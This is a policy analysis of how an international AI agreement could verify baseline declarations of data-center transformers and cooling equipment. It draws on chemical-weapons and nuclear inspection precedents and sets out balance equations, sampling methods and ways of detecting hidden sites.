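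The weapons came to light after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors documents and access to witnesses and, as Flatoff reports, arranged 32 visits. In May 2026 an OPCW team working at undeclared sites found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and mixing equipment. Abdulghany (*How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, 2026) adds that the team found hexamine, a common industrial chemical that Syria's sarin makers used as a stabilizer. Abdulghany, who runs a Syrian human rights group, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. Poor records might explain a stray trace in a sample, but they don't convincingly explain hidden rockets of the type that struck Ghouta.

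In June 2026 Syria's new government added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions to the country's declaration. The OPCW confirmed in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs found in May, the state news agency SANA reported. UN Geneva (2026) had prematurely written in June that the find closed a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts. In early November another OPCW team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

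Syria declared 26 locations in 2013, and the Associated Press (2026) reports that the OPCW has reason to believe there are about 100 more. If so, the original declaration named only about a fifth of the sites. Land mines, Israeli air strikes and missing records make the search for undeclared sites harder. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration".

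### Libya and Albania

Libya joined the Convention in early 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs, and declared about 25 tonnes of bulk mustard agent, along with ingredients and empty bombs. It had destroyed roughly half of the agent when the 2011 uprising stopped the work. That November, the new government told the OPCW that it had found several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and inspectors confirmed this in January 2012. The shells held only a small fraction as much agent as the declared bulk stock, but they were ready to fire.

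Inspectors had been visiting Libya's declared sites for years without learning about the shells. As with East Germany's SS-23s and most of Syria's hidden weapons, the information came from people who had replaced the government that hid the weapons. This limits how much reassurance a verifier can take from the record, because the known omissions come mostly from countries where a government fell, and nobody can say how many other declarations would prove incomplete if the same happened elsewhere.

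Albania's omission seems to have been honest. In 2003 it told the OPCW about some 16 tonnes of chemical agent in a mountain bunker, left over from the communist period and forgotten by later governments. A national grid company could just as easily overlook a shed of old transformers. If an AI agreement punished every late correction, owners who found such a shed would have a reason to keep quiet.

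### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any party demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site anywhere in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

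The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* says that the two sides can argue about the boundary of the site for several days, but the state must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Counting the notice period, that can be five days after the state learns which site the team wants to see. The inspectors then work under managed access, under which the state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, or let them choose only a sample of the buildings. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the parts they did not see comply with the convention.

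Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to five days can pass between notice of a challenge inspection and access to the site. That is enough time to clean a laboratory but probably not to move a large power transformer. Unit transformers, however, fit on ordinary trucks and could be removed in that time. The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, which can be a full day after it receives notice. A version for electrical equipment should require the state to start recording as soon as it receives notice, and should have satellites watch the site until the inspectors get there.

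In almost thirty years, no state has requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser requested an inspection. One deterrent is that the accuser has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence agencies work. The suspect could also move a hidden stock before the inspectors arrive and then benefit from a clean report. The Executive Council can consider charging an accuser for an abusive request, and a state that starts making requests can expect some in return.

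Politics probably matters more than procedure. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, conclude from a database of arms control treaties that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected state. That fits Syria, which Russia protected. After the Douma attack, the United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection might have settled questions about a particular building, but it would have done less to check Syria's declaration as a whole, because a request has to name a site and the rockets were found only after the new government opened its files.

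Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unexplained signs of large-scale computing should automatically trigger an inspection, so that an AI treaty does not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another. The same rule could apply to equipment records. If a country's transformer balance were 150 MVA short, inspectors would investigate without any government having to make an accusation. False alarms would be frequent, however, if the records were as inconsistent as the chemical trade figures.

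### What would work for transformers

A look-back date would work well in an AI agreement, but the three years that chemical companies had to report would be too short. A full history since 1946 would be pointless for equipment that thousands of firms buy routinely. The treaty required a long history from a few weapons programs and a short one from many companies. An AI agreement could similarly ask a few manufacturers for a long history of their large transformers and ask ordinary owners for much less.

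Company reporting through a national authority also suits commercial equipment, but it is weakest in a country that makes its own transformers, because the state suspected of stockpiling would be collecting the reports.

An AI agreement could also use thresholds, but in a different form. The chemical thresholds apply to each plant site, so an owner could stay below them by spreading a stock over many small sites. A set of 82 unit transformers would stand out in one warehouse but go unnoticed if spread across 20, so the agreement should count equipment by owner as well as by site. Unlike the chemical thresholds, its thresholds would also need regular revision as chips improve.

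The general purpose criterion is the hardest part of the treaty to copy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. But sarin is the easiest chemical case, and chlorine, which has many civilian uses, is a closer comparison to a transformer. The treaty allows chlorine if the types and quantities fit the stated purpose. That test would be of some use for AI equipment, since no utility needs 25 large chillers. However, chlorine has to be put into a munition to become a weapon, and the munition reveals its purpose. A transformer has no feature that marks it for AI use, even in service. An AI agreement would therefore have to make it an offense not to declare the equipment, whatever the owner's intent.

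Inspectors would also be unable to use chemical sampling, the method that first exposed Syria's concealment. Sarin breaks down into compounds that a swab can detect in a mixing room years after the weapons are gone. A warehouse that held transformers until last month may show no trace of them except marks on the floor. To establish what had been there, inspectors would need documents such as the factory's test report, the freight bill and the insurance policy. In Syria, too, inspectors found the hidden weapons only after they had the old government's papers.

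## How to draw up and check a baseline declaration of power and cooling equipment

Most of the records that could show where a transformer went belong to companies, so a treaty has to say which companies must hand them over, what equipment they must cover and by when. No treaty has done this for electrical equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a draft treaty that would register AI chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, but its register lists only chips and the links between them.

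The declaration described here is new and combines parts of their draft with lessons from START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear inspections. Thresholds, dates and worked figures without a source are untested proposals or assumptions.

### What to declare, and above what size

A list of every transformer would be useless, because the United States has more than 70 million distribution transformers in service and almost all of them are too small to matter. A list of only power transformers would be short and easy to check, but a state could run 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each without using any power transformers.

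Under a workable rule, data centers would list all their equipment above a certain size, and everyone else would list only what is not in service. Hospitals and factories would then not have to report transformers in use. The drawback is that a factory could later disconnect one of these transformers and sell it. Manufacturers' records would partly help with this, because they show who first bought each unit.

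| Item | Suggested threshold | Case for including it | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | Every unit of 10 MVA or more, in service or not | A large site needs two or three, and each has its own file at the maker | Most belong to the grid, and small sites need none |
| Unit transformers of 1 MVA or more | An owner has 10 MVA not in service | Sites of every size need them | Factories, shops and solar farms buy them too |
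| Medium-voltage breakers | An owner has five not in service | Few companies make them | Many industrial firms keep spares |
| Chillers | An owner has 3,000 tons of cooling not in service | Grid reserves don't include them | Some data centers need none |

The table leaves out low-voltage switchboards because too many workshops make them, and backup generators and batteries because a training site can do without them.

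The thresholds are based on the lean version of the 100,000-H100 site, which has no spare capacity and in which 10 MVA of unit transformers would run about 7,500 H100s. Companies under common control would count as one owner, so an owner could not stay below a threshold by splitting its stock among subsidiaries.

A fixed threshold would weaken as chips improve. If performance per watt rises 1.4-fold a year, the same 10 MVA will run the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in five years. Negotiators could divide the threshold by 1.4 each year, but after about four years it would fall below the rating of a single unit transformer, and owners would have to report every one. They could instead keep the threshold constant from the day chip tracking begins, assuming that no newer chips go missing afterward. This is simpler, but the declaration would then depend on the chip tracking it is supposed to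 back up.

### Who should report

Owners know where their equipment is, but they may have something to hide. Makers have less reason to lie about any one sale, and there are far fewer of them. However, a maker often knows only the first buyer, who may be a distributor or an electrical contractor, and doesn't hear about resales.

Asking both the makers and the owners of equipment to declare it takes more work, but it gives inspectors two lists that should agree unit by unit. Both groups should file by the same day, and neither should see the other's list first, so that an owner can't check what the makers reported before deciding what to admit. The comparison is much less useful when maker and owner answer to the same government, so inspectors there need evidence from outside the country.

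### How far back to look

Every party should report what it held on a single past date. START's negotiators did this, choosing the date only after it had passed. It is harder to decide how far back manufacturers and owners should list deliveries and sales.

The declaration could cover equipment bought since the start of 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and few buyers before then had any reason to expect limits on AI data centers, so this date would cover nearly everything bought with an agreement in mind. But it would miss transformers that a state bought earlier for ordinary reasons and could still use.

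A date of January 2018 would cover much more. World data-center capacity was about 97 GW at the end of 2024 and about 114 GW at the end of 2025. If it grew until the end of 2024 at 12% a year, the rate the IEA gives for electricity use, it was roughly 44 GW at the end of 2017. Suppliers have therefore delivered at least 60% of today's equipment since 2018. Each earlier year would add less equipment and more lost invoices, and an inspector can't tell whether an invoice was lost or withheld to hide a transformer.

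The 2018 date seems reasonable for unit transformers, breakers and chillers. For power transformers, makers could report as far back as their files go. There are few of these machines, they work for 40 years or more, and makers usually keep the design files in case a unit comes back for repair.

### Deadlines, and the risk in staging them

Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days after entry into force to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and register the chips. The register would list each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

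An appendix to the draft sets staged deadlines that closely match the time a cluster would need to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which the draft prohibits training.

| Cluster size | Deadline for registering | Time to reach the prohibited level |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | About a day at 10,000 |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days at 1,000 |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days at 100 |
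| Over 16 | Year 2 | Two years at 16 |

This order also suits the inspectors, because big clusters are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues describe a slower start, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They warn that staging might give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centers. In their schedule, inspectors and domestic officials, supported by aerial surveillance, would go to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone taking chips out.

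That schedule doesn't transfer directly to electrical equipment. A stored transformer does no computing while inspectors wait, so how easily its owner can move it matters more. Unit transformers fit on ordinary trucks, while a large power transformer takes weeks of planning to move. Owners and makers should therefore declare equipment that is not in service first, within 30 days. Data centers could have 120 days to list what they have installed.

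Requiring owners to report what they held on a single past day reduces the danger that Scher and colleagues describe. An owner who moves a transformer in the third month still has to report where it was on that day. The owner could leave it off the list, but records held by the maker, the trucking firm or the insurer could reveal the omission.

A thirty-day deadline is realistic only if work on the declaration begins before the agreement takes effect. Governments would need laws that compel companies to report, since the United States was late with its chemical declarations because it had no such law.

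### Stored, ordered and second-hand equipment

An entry for stored equipment should give the serial number, rating, storage site and planned use, along with the primary and secondary voltages of any transformer. The voltages would help inspectors distinguish transformers suited to data centers from those built for solar farms. Utilities could reasonably object to publishing the address of an emergency reserve, so inspectors might keep it confidential.

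The declaration should also cover equipment on order, which for American data centers probably includes about 25 GW of power transformers. Makers could report every order with a deposit, including reserved production slots, and name the buyer even when the buyer has not chosen a site. One objection is that many of these orders are duplicates, so the register would overstate what buyers will own until they cancel the extras. Each order should therefore be listed as provisional until the maker ships the unit.

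Buyers and sellers of second-hand equipment could both report each sale, and repair workshops could keep the original serial number on any unit they rewind. Scrapping needs the strictest rule. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Certification is practical for power transformers, but for unit transformers it would burden thousands of small firms, so a scrap dealer's receipt with a photograph of the nameplate might have to do. Such receipts are easy to fake, which makes every calculation that relies on them less reliable.

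### The equipment balance

Inspectors can combine the declarations in an equipment balance:

M = (S + P + I − E − D) − F

S is the stock at the look-back date, P is production since then, I is imports, E is exports, D is documented scrapping and F is the equipment that inspectors can match to a declared place. M is the missing equipment.

Suppose a country's factories have made 34,000 MVA of unit transformers for data centers since the look-back date. The balance leaves out older units, so the starting stock, S, is zero. The country has also imported 9,000 MVA and exported 3,000 MVA, so records show 40,000 MVA delivered. That is 16,000 units of 2.5 MVA, enough for about 30 GW of data centers. Owners have receipts for scrapping 300 MVA, and inspectors can match 38,900 MVA.

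M = (0 + 34,000 + 9,000 − 3,000 − 300) − 38,900 = 800 MVA

That is only 2% of deliveries, but it is 320 transformers, enough to equip about four sites of 100,000 H100s at 205 MVA per site, or six sites of the lean design.

Some or all of the 800 MVA gap could have an innocent explanation. If one unit in 200 fails each year and the average unit is four years old, owners have scrapped about 800 MVA. They documented only 300 MVA of that, so ordinary failures would explain 500 MVA of the gap. Equipment in transit could explain the rest, since two weeks of deliveries come to 385 MVA if suppliers now deliver 10,000 MVA a year.

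Many commercial data centers install spare transformers, which makes the count harder. A design that gives each block two transformers, each able to carry the full load, uses 410 MVA where the worked example uses 205. The operator could remove half of those transformers without shutting down any computers. Inspectors therefore have to count units, because they can't work out the number from a site's power use. If they counted only half of the 40,000 MVA and estimated the other half from power use, a 5% error in the estimate would be 1,000 MVA.

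The largest uncertainty is in sales recorded as going to other customers. Suppose factories, shops and solar farms appear to have bought another 160,000 MVA of similar transformers in the same years. If 1% of that capacity went to data centers under invoices that listed a contractor instead of the final user, the balance would miss 1,600 MVA.

| Source of error | Assumption | MVA | Sites of 205 MVA |
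|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping without receipts | 1 in 200 fails each year | 500 | 2.4 |
| Units in transit | Two weeks of deliveries | 385 | 1.9 |
| Redundancy | 5% error on half the stock | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| Other customers | 1% of their purchases mislabeled | 1,600 | 7.8 |

If all four errors pointed the same way, they would total about 3,500 MVA, or 17 sites. If they were independent, some would cancel, and the usual way of combining them, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives about 2,000 MVA, or ten sites.

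Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing one missing set of 205 MVA, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If errors are normally distributed, the balance would need a standard error of about 62 MVA (205 divided by 3.29), or 25 transformers out of 16,000. National totals cannot be that accurate.

How much doubt to accept is a political decision, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by how much uncertainty it would tolerate, and neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Talks on an AI agreement could stall in the same way over whether 200 or 800 MVA of missing capacity is acceptable.

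### From a total to a list

Inspectors can learn more from serial numbers than from a total. If makers and owners both report them, inspectors can identify the 320 machines that make up the missing 800 MVA, along with each one's first buyer and delivery date, and ask about them one at a time.

Inspectors can also check how alike the listed units are. If 200 owners lost them to floods and failures over eight years, the units would have many different ratings and voltages. A set for one hidden site would more likely be about 80 units with matching low-voltage windings. Inspectors could start with any such group, though a mixed list wouldn't prove that nothing was hidden.

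An owner could list transformers at a declared site when they are somewhere else, so matching the lists isn't enough. Inspectors can test for this by checking a random sample of entries. If 82 of the 16,000 entries are false, a sample of about 575 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 53 are false, the number of units in the lean design, the sample would have to be about 880 for the same chance.

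Inspectors must draw the sample from the whole list rather than check everything at a few sites. If all 82 false entries were at one site out of 200, visits to 60 random sites would include that site only 30% of the time. Sampling individual units avoids this problem, but inspectors might have to visit nearly every site and check the nameplates of about three units at each. They could do this without entering the computer halls, because most unit transformers stand outdoors beside the building.

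### Rebuilding past sales

Serial numbers, factory tests, shipping papers and warranty files could help to reconstruct sales that nobody had to report at the time.

Inspectors can use a serial number to identify a unit and may also be able to work out how many others exist. Many factories number their products in sequence, so a maker that reports 1,940 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 has to explain the missing 60 numbers. Inspectors can also estimate output without the maker's help. If they read 50 nameplates at random and the highest number is 4,900, the best estimate of the total is 4,900 + 4,900/50 − 1, or about 5,000. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War, and captured records later showed that their estimates were much more accurate than those of the intelligence agencies.

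Serial numbers could help inspectors check the declaration of a state that controls its own factories. China, for example, exports many transformers, and its officials can no longer change the numbers on units abroad. If a factory uses one sequence for domestic and foreign customers, inspectors could estimate its total output from the exported units. This method fails if a factory numbers export orders separately or puts a customer code in the number, so inspectors would need to learn each maker's system first.

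Before a transformer leaves the factory, technicians measure its winding resistance, voltage ratio, impedance and losses, and the customer normally receives a report of the results. The report also gives the rating and both voltages, which show what the unit could be used for. The measured values differ slightly from one unit to the next, so if an owner claims that a transformer with an unreadable plate is a particular missing one, a technician can repeat some of the measurements and check them against the report.

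Shipping papers show where equipment first went. A large power transformer usually has road permits, a crane contract and data from a shock recorder that travels with it. A unit transformer may have only a freight invoice addressed to a contractor's yard.

Warranty and service files can show whether the buyer ever used the equipment. Chiller makers often send their own technicians for the first start, and the maker of a large transformer usually supervises its assembly on site. A unit shipped in 2024 with no start-up report by 2027 might be in storage, waiting on a late project, or owned by a buyer who hired a different technician. Many units would fit this description, but the maker could list them in an afternoon.

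Scher and colleagues propose similar tracing for chips, using sales records from the previous few years. They suggest that foreign inspectors spot-check samples of the data and leave the full review to domestic authorities. This approach would be adequate for transformers in a country with independent manufacturers and courts, but much less so where the state owns the manufacturer.

### What inspectors managed in South Africa

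The best precedent for reconstructing past production figures from company files is the inspection of South Africa's nuclear program. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and accepted inspections that September. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check whether the country had declared all the enriched uranium it had made since the 1970s.

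Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that ran the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons, gave his country's view in a conference talk. He said the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies only from the day a state joins. Even so, inspectors in a country with a large nuclear industry have to examine the past to make sure that nothing undeclared has carried over. Inspectors checking a baseline for transformers would face the same difficulty.

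South Africa reported its holdings as of September 30, 1991, and filed the report a month later. It first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors thought these were not enough, and South Africa added accounts, import histories and the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Countries had to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's had "fortunately" survived from the mid-1970s.

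The team had too many records to read in full, so it checked a random selection for consistency and then studied the periods when output had risen or fallen. It compared the declared output with electricity use and with the hours each part of the plant had run. Transformer inspectors could do much the same with a factory's electrical steel purchases, electricity bills and test-room logbook. Forging several of these records so that they agree week by week over years is much harder than forging one.

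The records agreed with each other, but the uranium balance did not close, which the team blamed on the accounting. Managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully, but had no formal program for measuring the leftover depleted uranium because it was worth little, even though it was a major part of the balance. Unit transformers could cause the same problem, since companies usually keep better records of a power transformer that cost millions of dollars than of 80 smaller units.

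By September 1993 inspectors had made 22 missions to South Africa and carried out more than 150 inspections. The IAEA's follow-up report, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), says the team examined many thousands of records and substantially reduced the gap at the pilot plant. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and found the amount consistent with the declaration. A gap at a second, larger plant remained. Von Baeckmann and Dillon, who both worked on nuclear inspections at the agency, recalled that checking the declaration required considerable resources and broad cooperation from the South Africans.

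The agency also needed luck, because for the first year and a half it didn't know about the bombs. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the agency, points out in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that the 1991 declaration didn't mention the weapons program. The first inspection report didn't mention any signs of it. President de Klerk announced the program only in March 1993.

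In 1992 the inspectors visited a South African military site in the Kalahari Desert and saw a corrugated metal building, which they were told the air force used for storage and as a workshop. They correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, since South Africa had never carried out a test. But Stumpf says that in 1987 officials had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the site's two test shafts, and it was almost certainly the same building. An inspector who visits a warehouse of transformers will also have to rely partly on what the owner says they are for.

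By the day before the announcement, South African officials had destroyed most of the secret documents. Inspectors could still match identification numbers on surviving weapon parts to the logbooks workers had kept while building them. They found no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the program, because officials had treated it as ordinary metal. The IAEA did not reach the broader conclusion that South Africa had no undeclared nuclear material or activities until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the declaration.

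### Where the records would fail

South Africa's nuclear declaration was close to the best case for checking a baseline. One state corporation ran both enrichment plants, and the government wanted to end its international isolation and let inspectors go wherever they asked. A transformer baseline would involve hundreds of makers, some of which have closed or merged. Distributors who sold from stock may have a record only of the customer's payment, and few brokers keep files as old as the equipment they sell.

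North Korea shows what happens without cooperation. In 1992 the inspectors' samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had separated. When the agency demanded special inspections of two sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Stumpf cites North Korea and Iraq as evidence that special inspections easily become confrontational, and argues that openness by the state works far better. His own government had chosen to be open, and his argument gives little help in dealing with a state that has not. Transformers also leave no chemical traces, so inspectors would find fewer contradictions in the declaration of a state that controlled all the records than they found in North Korea's.

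Some records might exist but be withheld. South Africa withheld shipping documents to protect the foreign companies that had supplied its uranium, so the IAEA could not check those imports against the documents. Transformer makers would have similar reasons to protect their customers, especially where a sale broke another country's sanctions.

The treaty also has to specify how missing records will be treated. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors in effect do. Treating every lost invoice this way would punish careless firms along with dishonest ones. A fairer rule would excuse missing records from before negotiations opened and treat the loss of any later record as a violation.

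### What to do while talks continue

For that rule to work, each government would need to tell makers, distributors and large owners early on to keep their sales, test and service files. This would be the cheapest interim measure available, costing little more than storage, and it wouldn't commit anyone to a treaty. Ordinary rules often let companies discard invoices after five to ten years, so much of the evidence would be lost if negotiations lasted a decade without such an instruction.

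Registering new orders would do more. Makers already record these orders and could pass the details to their own government each quarter. Governments would exchange the lists only if an agreement followed. A register would not cover equipment that buyers already have. It might also lead buyers to hurry, though a rush would be far less harmful if the register recorded it.

A freeze on deliveries would stop stockpiling most directly, but it is hard to defend. It would delay hospitals, housing and power lines as well as data centers when equipment is already scarce, and manufacturers would owe damages on thousands of contracts. Buyers who heard about it in advance would buy up distributors' stock. A freeze limited to data centers would be fairer, but contractors place many of the orders and the final use is often unclear.

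A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a gentler model for chips. Sales of AI chips between member states would normally be approved. Sales of chipmaking machines would face stricter rules, because the machines stay useful for many years and a state could join, build up its industry and then leave. If tracking proved impossible, the fallback would be to stop making AI chips. Transformers last even longer than chipmaking machines, which is a reason for caution, but making them can't be banned because the whole economy depends on them.

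The best compromise may be to let deliveries continue but restrict the movement of equipment that is not in service. Owners would give 14 days' notice before sending it abroad, and sales to other participating states would be approved by default. This would address the loophole the Soviet Union used when it moved tanks beyond the Urals and gave missiles to its allies. The restriction would be voluntary until the agreement took effect, unless the parties agreed to apply it provisionally.

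### Late corrections

A declaration of this size will contain honest mistakes, as Albania's did, so owners need to be able to correct them without penalty. South Africa disclosed its weapons program late without being punished, and inspectors gained access to laboratories and staff that they hadn't known to ask about.

An unlimited amnesty would let a state hide equipment and declare it only when inspectors were about to find it. A reasonable limit would be one year, with no protection for any unit that inspectors had already asked about. After that year, the owner could still correct the list but would have to explain the delay and accept a visit.

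Governments could also pay owners to declare their equipment honestly. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from their owners, at a lower price if the chips are broken, or offering subsidized electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities. A buyback would be easier with transformers, because utilities are short of them and would put them to use. At Wood Mackenzie's price of $64,000 per MVA for a 20 MVA unit, buying back 800 MVA would cost about $50 million. This would work for companies with surplus stock, but a government keeping its transformers for a secret project would not sell them at any price.

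### Cost and confidentiality

Checking the declaration would take few inspectors. If they visited 200 sites and spent 12 person-days on each, the average for the chemical industry inspections of 2013, the first round would take 2,400 person-days, or about 11 inspectors working for a year. Utilities would do more of the compiling than data-center companies, because they own most of the power transformers. Many utilities already list their transformers in a maintenance database, so most of the effort would go into finding the files of old units and putting the lists in one format.

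Confidentiality may be a harder obstacle. A full list of a country's large transformers would help saboteurs attack its grid, and a cloud company's orders would show rivals where it plans to build. Daley argues that each gain in assurance can expose more secrets, and that better analysis makes this worse because a rival can store the data and analyze it years later. Governments then hold back data, doubt grows, and the other side asks for more access. He recommends collecting only what a specific check requires, limiting how long inspectors keep it, and letting the inspected party see how they used it.

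A declaration could follow this advice by locking in the list without revealing it. On the deadline, each owner would give inspectors a hash of every entry. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. The owner would mix a secret random number into each entry so that nobody could guess its contents. After inspectors drew their sample, the owner would reveal only the 575 entries in it, and inspectors would recalculate the codes to confirm that those entries had not changed since the deadline.

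Comparing owners' lists with makers' lists is harder, because it involves every serial number. Owners and makers could send their serial numbers, without addresses or prices, to an agreed body that reports only the ones that don't match. The parties would have to trust that body with the numbers, and a rival would still learn something about where new data centers were going from the entries that owners revealed over several years.

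## What would still reveal a data center built from old stock

If a state leaves a full set of transformers, switchgear and chillers out of its baseline declaration and no inspector notices, it still needs a building, a power supply, staff and a hall full of AI chips to train a model. Any of these can reveal the site. A stockpile weakens verification less if other detection methods work well without equipment records, and those methods work far better on large sites than on small ones.

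### Construction and staff

A transformer can sit unseen in a warehouse for years, but at most large sites it ends up outdoors in a substation. The Federation of American Scientists says an analyst can recognize a substation in a satellite image by its gray concrete lot, thin steel frames and blocky transformers. Before the transformers are installed, the analyst could already have seen crews clear the ground, pour foundations and put up the building's frame. Until the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may show roughly how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to start-up. Using stored equipment avoids the wait for deliveries, but the groundwork still takes months.

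Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation's report acknowledges this and concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Its clearest case of imagery exposing a violation is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35, and xAI began removing the extras after public complaints. That site's location was already well known, whereas a verifier looking for an undeclared site must search a whole country. Some substations are also indoors, particularly in hot, dry places.

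The people who build a data center could also reveal it. Allwork.Space (2025), a trade site, reports that one Mississippi campus employs roughly 3,000 workers. A 156 MW data center would probably need fewer, but even several hundred people would know that they had built something large.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the opposite design, a network of very small sites. According to the paper, the network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI thinks whistleblowers, challenge inspections and an early count of chips would very probably expose it, but this judgment is untested and concerns a treaty MIRI drafted. Syria is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers, because inspectors reached its hidden rockets only after the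 government fell.

### How small a site the other methods can find

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size below which each search method stops working. For satellites, that size depends on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment usually found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

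Electricity use could also reveal a data center, because data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and that 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. A utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also have steady loads that large. Power records are still a useful complement to images, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. However, the verifier needs the utility's cooperation to get them.

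The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions, with site loads from the worked example.

| Site | Load | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 156 MW | Detectable | Hard to hide, but inspectors can't fully rule it out |
| 10,000 H100s | 15.6 MW | Mostly detectable | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.6 MW | Much harder to find | Harder still |
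| 100 H100s | 0.16 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The boundary at about 10 MW comes largely from one test. Joshua Clymer built software that classifies buildings as data centers, and it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four below that level, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true boundary could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They say the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain, and they did not examine legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

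A fixed boundary in megawatts also corresponds to more computing power as chips improve. In the worked example, 10 MW supports about 6,400 H100s, which would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three days, 10<sup>25</sup> in about 26 days, and 10<sup>27</sup>, the cap in two of the proposals, in about seven years. Failing to detect sites of this size for some years could therefore be tolerable under a high cap but not under a low one.

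### Tracing chips to their owners

A verifier can also start from the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

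The limit could be too high or too low. A million missing chips would probably belong to many owners, so no single cluster would be nearly that large. But some chips with a known first buyer may since have gone to someone else, so the 15.7 million may include chips whose current holder is unknown.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal which building they are in. At the time of that count, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips. Its directory has grown since, but it still omits more than half of the world's AI computing power.

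### Why chips are the tighter limit

The case for concentrating on chips is that stored transformers can't compute anything. The computing power of a hidden site, in H100-equivalents, is the smaller of two numbers:

hidden capacity = min(C, E ÷ 1.56 kW)

Suppose a state has hidden 50,000 H100s and enough power and cooling equipment for 100,000. If inspectors find half the chips, the site shrinks by half, but if they find half the equipment, it stays the same size because the rest can still support all 50,000 chips.

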